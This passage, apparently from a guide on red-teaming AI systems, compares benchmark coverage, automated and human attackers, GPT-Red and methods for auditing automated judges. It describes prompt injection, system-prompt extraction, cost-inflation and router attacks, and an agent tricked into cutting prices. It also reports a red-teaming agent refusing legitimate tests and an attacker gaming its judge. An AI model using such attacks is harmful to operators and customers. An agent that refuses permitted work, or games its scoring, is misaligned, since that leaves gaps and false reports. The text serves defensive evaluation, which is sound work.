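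None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, and their scoring, which covers only the model's answers, would miss it. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack called OverThink, which made models produce up to 46 times as much hidden reasoning while their answers stayed correct. Another attack, ThinkTrap, cut a service to 1 per cent of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. To detect such attacks, a test has to record the length, time and cost of each reply, and how many other customers the system can still serve.

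None of the six benchmarks tests attacks through model internals either. The disruption row and the internals column together contain nine of the 18 untested cells. The other nine, which may matter more to the shop, include typing in a false refund policy (hijacking by instruction) and talking the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions (exfiltration by instruction). A shop that ran all six benchmarks would still not have tested the fraudster's most obvious approach. Other public tests do include it. For example, participants in Gray Swan's first competition attacked agents directly to make them take forbidden actions.

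### How the denominator decides the answer

The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25 per cent, but those six contain 409 of the 507 leaves (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0), or 81 per cent. The same benchmarks can therefore appear to miss most of the possible attacks or to cover most of them, depending on whether one counts cells or leaves.

| What counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
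| Cells, without the partly tested ones | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Leaves in the tested cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Leaves, without those in partly tested cells | 278 of 507 | 55% |

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells. They argue that service disruption has few leaves because researchers have neglected it, and that this doesn't make it less dangerous. The leaf count also credits a benchmark with attacks it doesn't contain. HarmBench has 18 methods, while its four cells contain 364 leaves, so HarmBench would test only 5 per cent of those leaves even if every method matched a different one.

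However, the percentage depends on how the rows and columns are divided. Finer divisions can raise it as well as lower it, contrary to what Iyer and colleagues claim. Suppose they split safety bypass into two rows, such as hate speech and help with crime, and HarmBench tested both with the same techniques. The benchmarks would then touch ten of 30 cells, or 33 per cent. If they instead split service disruption into the three kinds they describe, the result would be six of 36, or 17 per cent. The finding that none of the six benchmarks tests service disruption is more reliable than the 25 per cent, because it holds under any division.

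### The exfiltration cell with no leaves

Iyer and colleagues credit InjecAgent and AgentDojo with testing exfiltration by indirect injection, one of the six tested cells. But their taxonomy lists no attacks in that cell, and they describe it as a gap in the literature, even though 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases are about stealing data.

The likely cause is that they classified benchmarks and leaves in different ways. They placed most of HarmBench's methods by finding the matching leaf. For the agent benchmarks, they chose a row directly from the attacker's goal, so stealing data counted as exfiltration. But an attack that makes an agent email out a customer's address also makes the agent take an action, and the taxonomy probably files such attacks under hijacking, which has 45 leaves for indirect injection.

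Applying the taxonomy's rule to the benchmarks would place them in five cells instead of six. Under the benchmarks' rule, some of the 45 leaves would move down a row, but the leaf count would stay at 81 per cent. Neither correction changes the overall result much. But the difference between the rules casts doubt on the finding that indirect injection is used almost exclusively to hijack tools, which may partly reflect how the team sorted the leaves.

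### Whether empty cells matter equally

Counting the grid's cells gives each one the same weight, about 4 per cent of the total, regardless of how likely or harmful the attack is. The next table uses invented weights for two products: the shop's chatbot and a chatbot that writes stories and has no tools or private data. "Tested" is the share of the weight in cells that the three benchmarks touch.

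| Target | Shop: weight | Shop: tested | Stories: weight | Stories: tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Hijacking | 45 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Service disruption | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 | 90 |

With these weights, the same three benchmarks cover 40 per cent of the shop's concerns and 90 per cent of the story chatbot makers' concerns. Nobody can measure such weights precisely, but writing them down at least lets a team debate them.

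The column for model internals shows why a general weight wouldn't work. One attack in this column suppresses the words a model uses to refuse. It succeeded on 96 per cent of a set of harmful requests, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 69 per cent of the same requests. This should worry a developer about to publish a model's weights a great deal more than a shop that rents a closed model, because the shop's customers see only the finished text.

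Even so, the shop shouldn't cross out the whole column. Iyer and colleagues count only six leaves in the entire taxonomy that require access to the weights or hardware, so at least 27 of this column's 33 leaves don't. One of the column's attacks targets routers, the components that send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Adding text before each question can make the router send nearly all of them to the expensive model, which raised costs up to eightfold in one test. If the shop uses a router, a rival could do this from the chat box.

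### Counting the techniques that succeed

A benchmark can touch a cell with a few similar attacks and leave a better one untried. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, therefore look at individual techniques and count those that work. They reason that a system is only as robust as its resistance to the technique it handles worst. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the system survives the best attack of class *c*. If a test uses only the classes in a set *S*, which is part of the full set *C*, then

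min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*.

The test makes the system look more robust than it is unless *S* contains the weakest class. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but in only 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

The program AutoPI works through a taxonomy of 34 techniques for indirect injection, divided into 132 sub-techniques. These differ in how the attacker words the hidden instruction, for example as an order from an authority or in another language. For each scenario, a model writes one injection per sub-technique and rewrites those that fail. Coverage is the share of techniques with at least one success against a given target model. Rainbow Teaming's grid of working prompts is an earlier version of this idea.

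The table compares AutoPI with two other programs on AgentDojo, all targeting the open model Qwen3.6-35B. For the success rates, all had about the same computing budget or less, but the other two had larger budgets for the technique counts, which should have helped them.

| Program | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
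| AutoPI, improving one good attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacking model | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

The program that broke the most scenarios used a narrow range of techniques. Over 99 per cent of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model to resist only those attacks might leave it vulnerable to other techniques.

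AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it searches with the same taxonomy that defines the score. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measured, without the taxonomy, how much the wording of successful attacks differed. AutoPI led on the scenarios that AgentDojo's stock attack didn't break. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one version of this measure and beat it on the other.

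Even a full score would show little about how often attacks succeed, since one success per technique is enough to earn it. It also wouldn't measure techniques missing from the taxonomy or combinations of techniques. AutoPI covers one technique at a time, while real injections typically combine about three.

A low score is ambiguous too. Against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, nine of the 34 techniques worked, even though AutoPI tried every sub-technique in the scenarios it couldn't break. The other 25 may be ineffective against this model, or AutoPI may have written poor examples of them. A red team that uses this measure should record how many times it tried each technique as well as whether the technique ever worked.

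### Looking for unsafe actions that a benchmark misses

AutoPI assumes an attacker, but *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary or ambiguous requests that lead an agent to use its tools unsafely. In one case, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and take the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious one.

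Nobody can list every unsafe scenario, so they estimate what a benchmark misses:

1. A model turns each benchmark case into a safety rule, such as an order to confirm the recipient before paying.
2. The researchers select a small set of rules that together prevent all the unsafe behaviour in the benchmark.
3. A model lists sequences of tool calls that real users might need, works out how each could go wrong, and writes new test cases.
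4. The agent attempts these cases while the researchers add the rules to its instructions one at a time. A case drops out as soon as a judge model calls the agent's behaviour safe.

The "uncovered rate" is the share of new cases that are still unsafe at the end. It is roughly the opposite of coverage, because the rate would be zero if the agent had already learned every necessary rule from the benchmark.

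The rate ranged from 5.6 to 78 per cent across three benchmarks, with four environments each and three older models as agents. Much of this variation comes from the agent. In five environments from one benchmark, the rate was 6.6 to 13.4 per cent for GPT-5 but 27.8 to 46.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B. A cautious agent may behave safely without any rules, and the method then counts the case as covered even if the benchmark contains nothing like it.

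The new cases matter just as much. In a health environment with GPT-4o mini as the agent, the method's uncovered rate was 69.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent on the same benchmark when the researchers simply asked a model to write unsafe cases.

Repeated runs can also make the rate too low. Suppose the rules don't help with a certain case and the agent is unsafe in 90 per cent of runs. After ten independent runs, the case would still be in the pool with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In the other 65 per cent of outcomes, the agent would have behaved safely at least once by luck, and the case would count as covered.

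A rate of zero would therefore show only that this agent, with these rules, handled the cases that one generator wrote. Chen and colleagues don't claim to measure absolute completeness. They found that the rate rose with the number of generated cases and then levelled off, but a different generator might have kept finding new problems. The shop will probably get more use from the new cases than from the percentage, because it can add them to its own tests.

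### Measuring coverage inside the model

The measures described so far all need someone to name the kinds of attack or write the scenarios. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at the activations that a set of test prompts produces inside the model. It adapts an idea from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run.

They first give the model 100 harmful prompts and record its activations. A statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. Some directions seem to match recognisable subjects, such as weapons or self-harm. For a test prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), the score on direction *j* is

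*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*),

where *v*ⱼ is the direction and *μ* is the average over the 100 original prompts. In the simplest of six measures, coverage is the share of the 64 directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. Other measures count pairs of directions that one prompt activates together, or how many clusters of similar prompts the tests reach.

A good measure should rise when testers add new attacks but not when they add irrelevant prompts. On SorryBench, a set of harmful prompts, the average of the six new measures rose by 7.7 per cent when the researchers added successful jailbreaks, 5.8 per cent when they added ordinary harmful prompts, and 0.8 per cent when they added harmless ones. The new measures therefore distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts much better than from other harmful prompts. Older measures, which count the activity of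 individual neurons, rose by 21.6 per cent when the researchers added harmless prompts.

In the researchers' results for another set of prompts, a plain collection of harmful requests already scored 100 per cent on two of the six measures for a Qwen model, so adding successful jailbreaks could not raise either score. A team that stopped testing at 100 per cent would have missed attacks that worked.

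The score also depends on which 100 prompts define the directions. The average score was 25 per cent lower when the test prompts covered different categories of harm from those 100. If the team forgets fraud when choosing the 100 prompts, the score may not show that fraud is missing from the tests. The measure also requires access to the model's activations, which the shop doesn't have. Wei and colleagues tested it only on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and leave open whether it works on much larger ones.

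### Justifying what is left untested

The shop can use the grid of targets and techniques without adopting any of these percentages. As in the email assistant's plan, each cell needs a decision, a reason for it and an event that would lead the shop to reconsider it. The entries below are examples for a chatbot that reads only text.

| Cell | Decision | Reason | Reconsider when |
|---|---|---|---|
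| Safety bypass, cross-modal | No tests | The chatbot accepts no pictures or sound | Customers can upload photos of damaged goods |
| Safety bypass, obfuscation | 20 attempts | The provider has published extensive tests of the same model | The provider replaces the model, or the shop fine-tunes it |
| Hijacking, model internals | No tests | Outsiders can't reach the activations | The shop switches to a model whose weights are public |
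| Service disruption, indirect injection | Test the spending limit only | The system stops any request that costs more than a fixed sum | Someone raises or removes the limit |

Reasons like these are about the product, so someone outside the team can check them. "No benchmark exists" is a poor reason because it describes what researchers have built, not what an attacker can do. A cell's lack of leaves is also a poor reason. The cell for exfiltration by indirect injection has none, yet it contains one of the attacks the shop should fear most.

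The team should also look at the leaves before crossing out a cell. The router attack would be easy to miss because it is listed under "model internals", a heading that sounds irrelevant to a company that rents its model.

When the reason is another safeguard, the team has to test that safeguard. The spending limit should stop an expensive request however the attacker provokes it, so a few deliberately expensive requests can replace a long search for injections. Some of these requests should make the chatbot call its tools repeatedly, in case the limit counts only the text the chatbot writes.

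## Human and automated attackers compared

Once the shop has chosen which cells to test, it has to divide the work between people and programs. In the largest public data set, programs seem to succeed more often. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 players of Crucible, an online collection of hacking puzzles, made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges built on language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 69.5 per cent for automated work and 47.6 per cent for manual work, although players who succeeded by hand usually finished sooner. The authors work at Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible, which has a commercial interest in the result because it has since built an automated red-teaming agent.

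### What the 69.5 per cent counts

In a typical Crucible challenge, the player has to extract a secret that the model has been instructed not to reveal. Players can type into a web page or send requests from a script. The platform confirms each solution with a signed token, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful.

Mulla and colleagues calculate the two percentages from pairs of one player and one challenge, and count a pair as a success if the player ever solved the challenge. Their results table implies about 6,630 pairs. Only 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded.

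| How the player worked | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With scripts only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

The 69.5 per cent combines the last two rows. Some players who used both methods may have found the solution by hand, but this doesn't explain automation's advantage, because counting the mixed pairs as manual would widen the gap from 22 to 29 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 5.2 per cent as the share of users who automated, but this is probably the share of pairs, since 347 out of 6,630 pairs is also 5.2 per cent.

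Players didn't report whether they had used a script, so the researchers had to infer it:

1. They divided each player's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes. This gave 19,823 sessions.
2. Simple rules settled the clear cases. A session counted as automated if it had over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer.
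3. A trained classifier picked out likely cases among the rest, mainly from the number of requests, the regularity of their timing and the variety of internet addresses.
4. Two language models read these sessions. GPT-4o labelled 881 sessions as automated and Claude 3.7 labelled 580.

The final count was 868. Mulla and colleagues write that one model's vote was enough, but that rule would have produced a count of at least 881, so their description must be incomplete. They also admit that the method probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

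A more serious problem is that these rules partly define automation by the number of messages sent. Someone who pastes in 1,001 messages by hand counts as automated, while a script that needs nine requests counts as manual. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. If every attempt, manual or automated, had a 1 in 500 chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once 1.6 per cent of the time, and 472 attempts 61 per cent of the time. The number of attempts alone could therefore give automated sessions a large advantage. This advantage matters to the shop if a fraudster can send hundreds of messages, but much less if the shop blocks an account after 20 suspicious ones.

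### Skill, type of challenge and speed

The published table suggests that players who wrote scripts didn't choose easier challenges than manual players did. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by the number of automated pairs on it gives about 48 per cent, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

Skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who can script an attack probably knows more about language models than a casual visitor and may be more determined. The median player made 18 attempts, and 41 per cent of players never solved anything. The ten-request rule puts nearly all the casual visitors in the manual group. Mulla and colleagues do not control for skill, so the 22-point gap reflects differences between the players as well as between the methods.

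Automated attackers had a higher success rate than human attackers on 25 of the 30 challenges. The table's counts of automated pairs are estimates based on rounded percentages.

| Challenge | The player's goal | Automated pairs | Solved by hand | Solved with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear4 | Extract protected information from the system prompt | 39 | 84% | 95% |
| Puppeteer3 | Make the model write a set phrase | 34 | 52% | 72% |
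| Popcorn | Read a hidden database table | 22 | 0% | 50% |
| Extractor | Extract knowledge the model protects | 17 | 33% | 27% |
| Brig1 | Make an agent run system commands | 16 | 4% | 6% |
| Librarian | Read protected database contents | 4 | 41% | 25% |

Mulla and colleagues conclude that programs are best at systematic exploration and that people sometimes do better when a challenge rewards creativity. For example, one script got into Popcorn's hidden table on its 614th attempt, and one person solved another challenge on the 12th by presenting the request as a guessing game. But Popcorn and Librarian are similar database challenges with opposite results. Neither result is reliable, because only about four players attacked Popcorn purely by hand and only about four used automation on Librarian. The shop can't predict from these data which of its own cells would suit a person.

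The difference in speed is even less useful. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, but the two medians give 7.7. People have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the quick manual solutions come mostly from easy challenges, as Mulla and colleagues point out. The paper's text also gives a manual solving time for the Popcorn challenge, although the table records no manual solution. Many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or open models of similar age, so none of these rates applies to current systems.

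### Twelve defences and 500 people

A fairer test has people and programs attack the same targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defences with methods that adapt to each one.

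| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers, reminders or other protective text to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
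| Secret knowledge | Hides a check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. The figure for Data Sentinel is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

The automated attack on most of the agent defences was a search. A language model proposed new versions of an attack text, the defended system ran them, and a second model commented on the results and scored them from 1 to 10. Promising versions went back to the first model, for up to 800 queries in all. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, AgentDojo's stock attack never worked, but the search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. Replaying stored prompts and running this search both count as "automated red teaming", so a plan that specifies only automation omits the most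 important detail, which is whether the attack adapts to the results.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. In an appendix, they compare people with the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
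| The best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| The search, run once | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

This table can be used to argue for either human or automated attackers. The human attackers as a group beat the program, but the program beat two of the three people who attempted every scenario. The third beat it by six points, or about two scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues explain why it is difficult to compare human and automated attackers. Participants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted attempts with a script, so their average result is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. People also think for much longer before each attempt than a program takes to make one, so counting queries favours people, while counting hours might favour the program. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the program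 puts the same effort into each.

The number of attackers also matters. The crowd's score counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, but the program had only one run. Two runs would break about 90 per cent of the scenarios and four runs 99 per cent, according to the earlier formula for repeated attempts. The formula probably overstates the gain here too, but Nasr and colleagues also expect repeated runs to help a lot.

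The contest's success rates per submission can mislead. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 per cent succeeded with it, though a filter is unlikely to make a model easier to hijack. The prizes rewarded the shortest working attack, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each one that worked raised the rate. The shop should ignore such rates when it chooses a defence, and it shouldn't expect one hired tester to match the combined score of several hundred people.

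### From recruited experts to GPT-Red

OpenAI has moved from human testers towards automated ones. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has recruited outside testers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. The company wanted them to discover new risks, get past existing safeguards, supply specialist knowledge and give an independent view.

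Human testers found some problems that a list of known attacks would probably have missed. Those testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Others got DALL-E to produce sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", words for things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release.

Each campaign starts with a threat model. OpenAI's staff choose the subjects to test and pair each with questions about who might cause harm and to whom. The subjects determine whom to recruit. Testing GPT-4 required scientists and security specialists, while misinformation and biased pictures mattered more for DALL-E 3. The staff also choose which version to test. An early model without safeguards shows what the system can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. The released product includes every safeguard, but the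 public is already using it.

To make the findings reusable, testers record each prompt and reply in a set format, with a category, a risk level and the reasons for that level. OpenAI can turn these records into an automated test, sometimes using a model to write more prompts like the testers' own. It can then use the test to check whether later versions of the model being tested still refuse what they should.

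In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to find attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI announced a much larger system, GPT-Red, in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how it learned to attack:

1. The training system picks a task, a target model and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page.
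2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the target send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the target, studies the responses and submits its best version.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack stays within the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The target attempts the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
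6. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent over time.

Under the threat model, GPT-Red can usually change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and query the target a limited number of times. The validity check is essential because GPT-Red could otherwise "win" by changing something no real attacker controls.

GPT-Red's assignment is much narrower than the experts' was, because someone else supplies the goal and entry point for each run. GPT-Red could find a better way to attack the shop through its reviews, but it wouldn't reveal that the shop had forgotten to list reviews as an entry point.

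### How far GPT-Red's results go

OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and human red teamers in 13 per cent. The scenarios came from OpenAI's copy of the second public agent competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. This doesn't contradict the 100 per cent success rate that Nasr and colleagues found for human attackers, because their figure pools the successes of a whole crowd, on different models and scenarios.

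Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to practise on the target. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, the ordinary model they trained GPT-Red from. It roughly matched the human attackers when it could write only one attack, and did much better when it could query the target and revise. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the results don't show GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red didn't explore.

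The most realistic test targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. A fraudster would want similar things from the shop's chatbot but would have no such simulation to practise on.

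OpenAI turned GPT-Red's findings into tests more systematically than it had with the experts' reports. It ran each attack several times, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also kept some data sets and the whole subject of coding out of training. Holding out material in this way is a useful precaution for any team that uses the same collection of attacks to repair and test a model.

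The results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so this result is weak evidence about other attackers. On attacks and kinds of task that the researchers had held back, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which provides an outside check, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20 per cent of cases.

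There is less outside evidence about GPT-Red, because OpenAI is not releasing it and other researchers can't repeat the comparison with people. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, who finds the results promising but expects human expertise to remain very important. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with discovering attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, but the article reports that an unconnected team of people devised a very similar attack at about the same time, for a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found the attack first, and has acknowledged the team's work in its paper.

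OpenAI continues to use human testers and outside groups. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take a long conversation or use images. MIT Technology Review describes one way to combine human testers with GPT-Red, in which people find an attack and GPT-Red looks for all its variations.

### Whether automated attacks still cluster

The usual argument for human testers is that their attacks are more varied. Verma and colleagues reviewed evidence for this, all of it from 2024 or earlier.

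Wallace and colleagues later found that an automated attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because an attack that worked once kept earning rewards. Training against many models with different weaknesses made this less likely. In one experiment with nine target models, attacks that beat one model often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. This is indirect evidence of variety, since two versions of the same trick can also differ in which models they beat. Wallace and colleagues judged variety within a single task by reading the attacks.

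Another approach is to require variety. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research program that must vary its tests' setting, role, language, format and kind of interaction. This prevents simple paraphrases, but people chose the list of things to vary.

Nasr and colleagues' search tried many encodings, languages and disguises without such instructions, though every strategy the researchers noticed was already in the literature or online. But the trained attacker in the earlier AutoPI comparison broke the most scenarios while relying almost entirely on claims of authority. So the 2024 description no longer fits every program, but a program can still have a high success rate with little variety in its attacks.

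None of these studies measures human and automated attacks on the same scale. The shop could do this itself by collecting 50 successful attacks from a tester and 50 from a program. Someone who doesn't know which is which would sort them by technique and count the techniques in each group. The groups must be the same size, because a program that contributes 5,000 attacks will probably cover more techniques just because it has more chances.

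### An agent that assembles the attacks

Even with a toolkit such as PyRIT, someone has to choose the attacks, write the code and read the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent that does this work when given a goal in plain language. It can use more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. All three authors work at Dreadnode, which makes the agent.

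They tested it on 68 harmful goals against Llama Scout, a medium-sized open model that Meta released in April 2025, and reported a success rate of about 85 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that one operator ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours, using only three kinds of attack and five transformations. A full assessment would take days, and a result against a model of that size and age is weak evidence about the best current models.

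Dheekonda and colleagues claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but no one has formally compared it with expert testers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and targets with little history of attacks. The claimed saving also leaves out much of the time needed to check the results. If 85 per cent of the 674 attacks counted as successes, a person would have about 573 findings to read. At two minutes each, that would take about 19 hours, over six times as long as the run.

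The agent's safety training can also leave gaps in the tests. Dheekonda has seen it refuse to put together legitimate tests because the underlying model classified the goal as harmful. Partly for this reason, the researchers used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge. A team that uses such an agent should record its refusals separately. If the agent refuses to write attacks about self-harm, the report will contain no successful ones, and a reader might conclude that the target is safe.

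### Auditing an automated judge

Using one model as both attacker and judge is also risky because, as Zhang and colleagues found, models that write effective tests are not necessarily reliable judges. When other models reviewed the verdicts, they largely agreed on whether the target had failed, but agreed less on how serious the failure was and why.

In CART, the program also uses these scores to choose what to test next. It keeps an average risk score for each category and runs more of its later tests on categories with high averages. If the judge counted every mention of a refund as a serious failure, the program would use many of its tests on refunds and neglect other harms. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend independent review.

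A program can also learn to exploit its judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker got high scores by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. These scores did not measure how well the defence worked. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand for such errors. Even AgentDojo's automatic checks were sometimes wrong in the contest, and human judges had to decide the appeals.

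More attempts also make a false success more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Over eight attempts, the length of an average manual session on Crucible, the chance of at least one false success is 8 per cent. Over 472 attempts, it is 99 per cent. A program that allowed that many attempts and stopped at the first flagged reply would report a success for nearly every goal, even against a perfectly safe system. Crucible avoided this with its signed tokens, but a plan that tests for offensive text has no equivalent.

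The remedy is to have people read a sample of both the flagged and unflagged replies. The next table uses invented numbers for 10,000 replies from the shop's chatbot.

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 300 | 9,700 |
| Random sample that people read | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful replies in the sample | 80 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful replies in the whole group | 240 | 97 |

The judge flagged 300 replies as harmful, and the audit estimates that 337 were. About 60 of the flagged replies were false alarms, and the judge missed about 97 harmful ones, or 29 per cent of the estimated total. The two totals are close only because the false alarms offset most of the misses. A team that read only the flagged replies would find the false alarms but not the misses.

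The estimate of 97 is rough because it is based on three harmful replies in a sample of 300. The 95 per cent range runs from about 20 to 280. Even if the sample had contained no harmful replies, the upper limit by the rule of three would still be 1 per cent, or 97 misses.

Reading more replies would narrow the range, but it is more efficient to focus on replies where errors are likely. The shop could run two judges, then read every reply on which they disagree and a random sample of the rest. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the judges disagreed on a minority of responses, which included most of the attacks that a person counted as successful. The random sample is still necessary because both judges can make the same mistake.

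The people who read the replies shouldn't see the judge's verdict, which could influence theirs. The shop should also audit attacks by people and attacks by programs separately, because a judge that is accurate on a tester's conversations may be much less accurate on text that a program has refined against that judge's score over 800 queries.

### Which work to give to people

On present evidence, the shop could divide the main tasks as follows.

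| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms, actors and entry points | People | GPT-Red and Dreadnode's agent both need someone to supply the goal |
| Explore a new feature | People, with scripts to hand | OpenAI's outside testers found failures that nobody had listed |
| Improve an attack on a fixed goal | A program that can query the target | The search and GPT-Red both found attacks that simpler methods missed |
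| Attack through long conversations or images | People for now | GPT-Red is weak at both |
| Rerun old attacks and write variations | A program | The work is repetitive, and the goal is already clear |
| Score the results | A program, with people reading samples | Automated judges make mistakes in both directions |

The shop might give a skilled tester two days to look for weaknesses in its refund function, then have a program develop her best ideas overnight. She would need to read the program's successes the next day, since the judge may have marked some failed attacks as successful.

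The studies don't show whether a shop with $10,000 should spend it on a tester or on computing. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computation to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, and Mulla and colleagues recorded time but not money. The studies also compare only attackers, so they don't show whether a program can imitate a customer who misunderstands an answer about a return.

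It is also unclear how much a person gains from using a program. Crucible's players solved fewer challenges when they mixed scripts and manual work than when they used only scripts, but some of them may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand. A fair experiment would randomly assign testers of similar skill to work by hand, with a program, or both ways, give each group the same budget, and use judges who don't know which group produced each result.

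## What reviews of red-teaming practice conclude

In their 2024 review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how organisations run red-teaming exercises and what they do with the findings, which comparisons of attackers don't show. Security theatre is a precaution that reassures people without protecting them.

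The review covers six real exercises, 104 research papers, and the public comments that companies, academics and others sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Feffer and colleagues found the exercises through reports and news stories, and most of the papers by searching five databases for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak". They found other papers by following references. They acknowledge that companies may do more than they publish. The review can therefore show how much published practice varies, but an exercise with no published threat model may still have had one.

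### Six exercises with little in common

The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the DEF CON hacker conference.

| Aspect | How the exercises differed |
|---|---|
| Scope | Some looked for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, but more looked for anything "harmful" |
| Testers | Chosen experts, crowdworkers or conference visitors, or other language models |
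| Access | Usually through an API, though some experts also had a version without safeguards |
| Time | About 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowds, and six or seven months of testing in two other exercises |
| Reporting | Three published examples of harmful output, and one of these published its full set of attacks |
| Cost | Usually the pay of crowdworkers, never the full cost |

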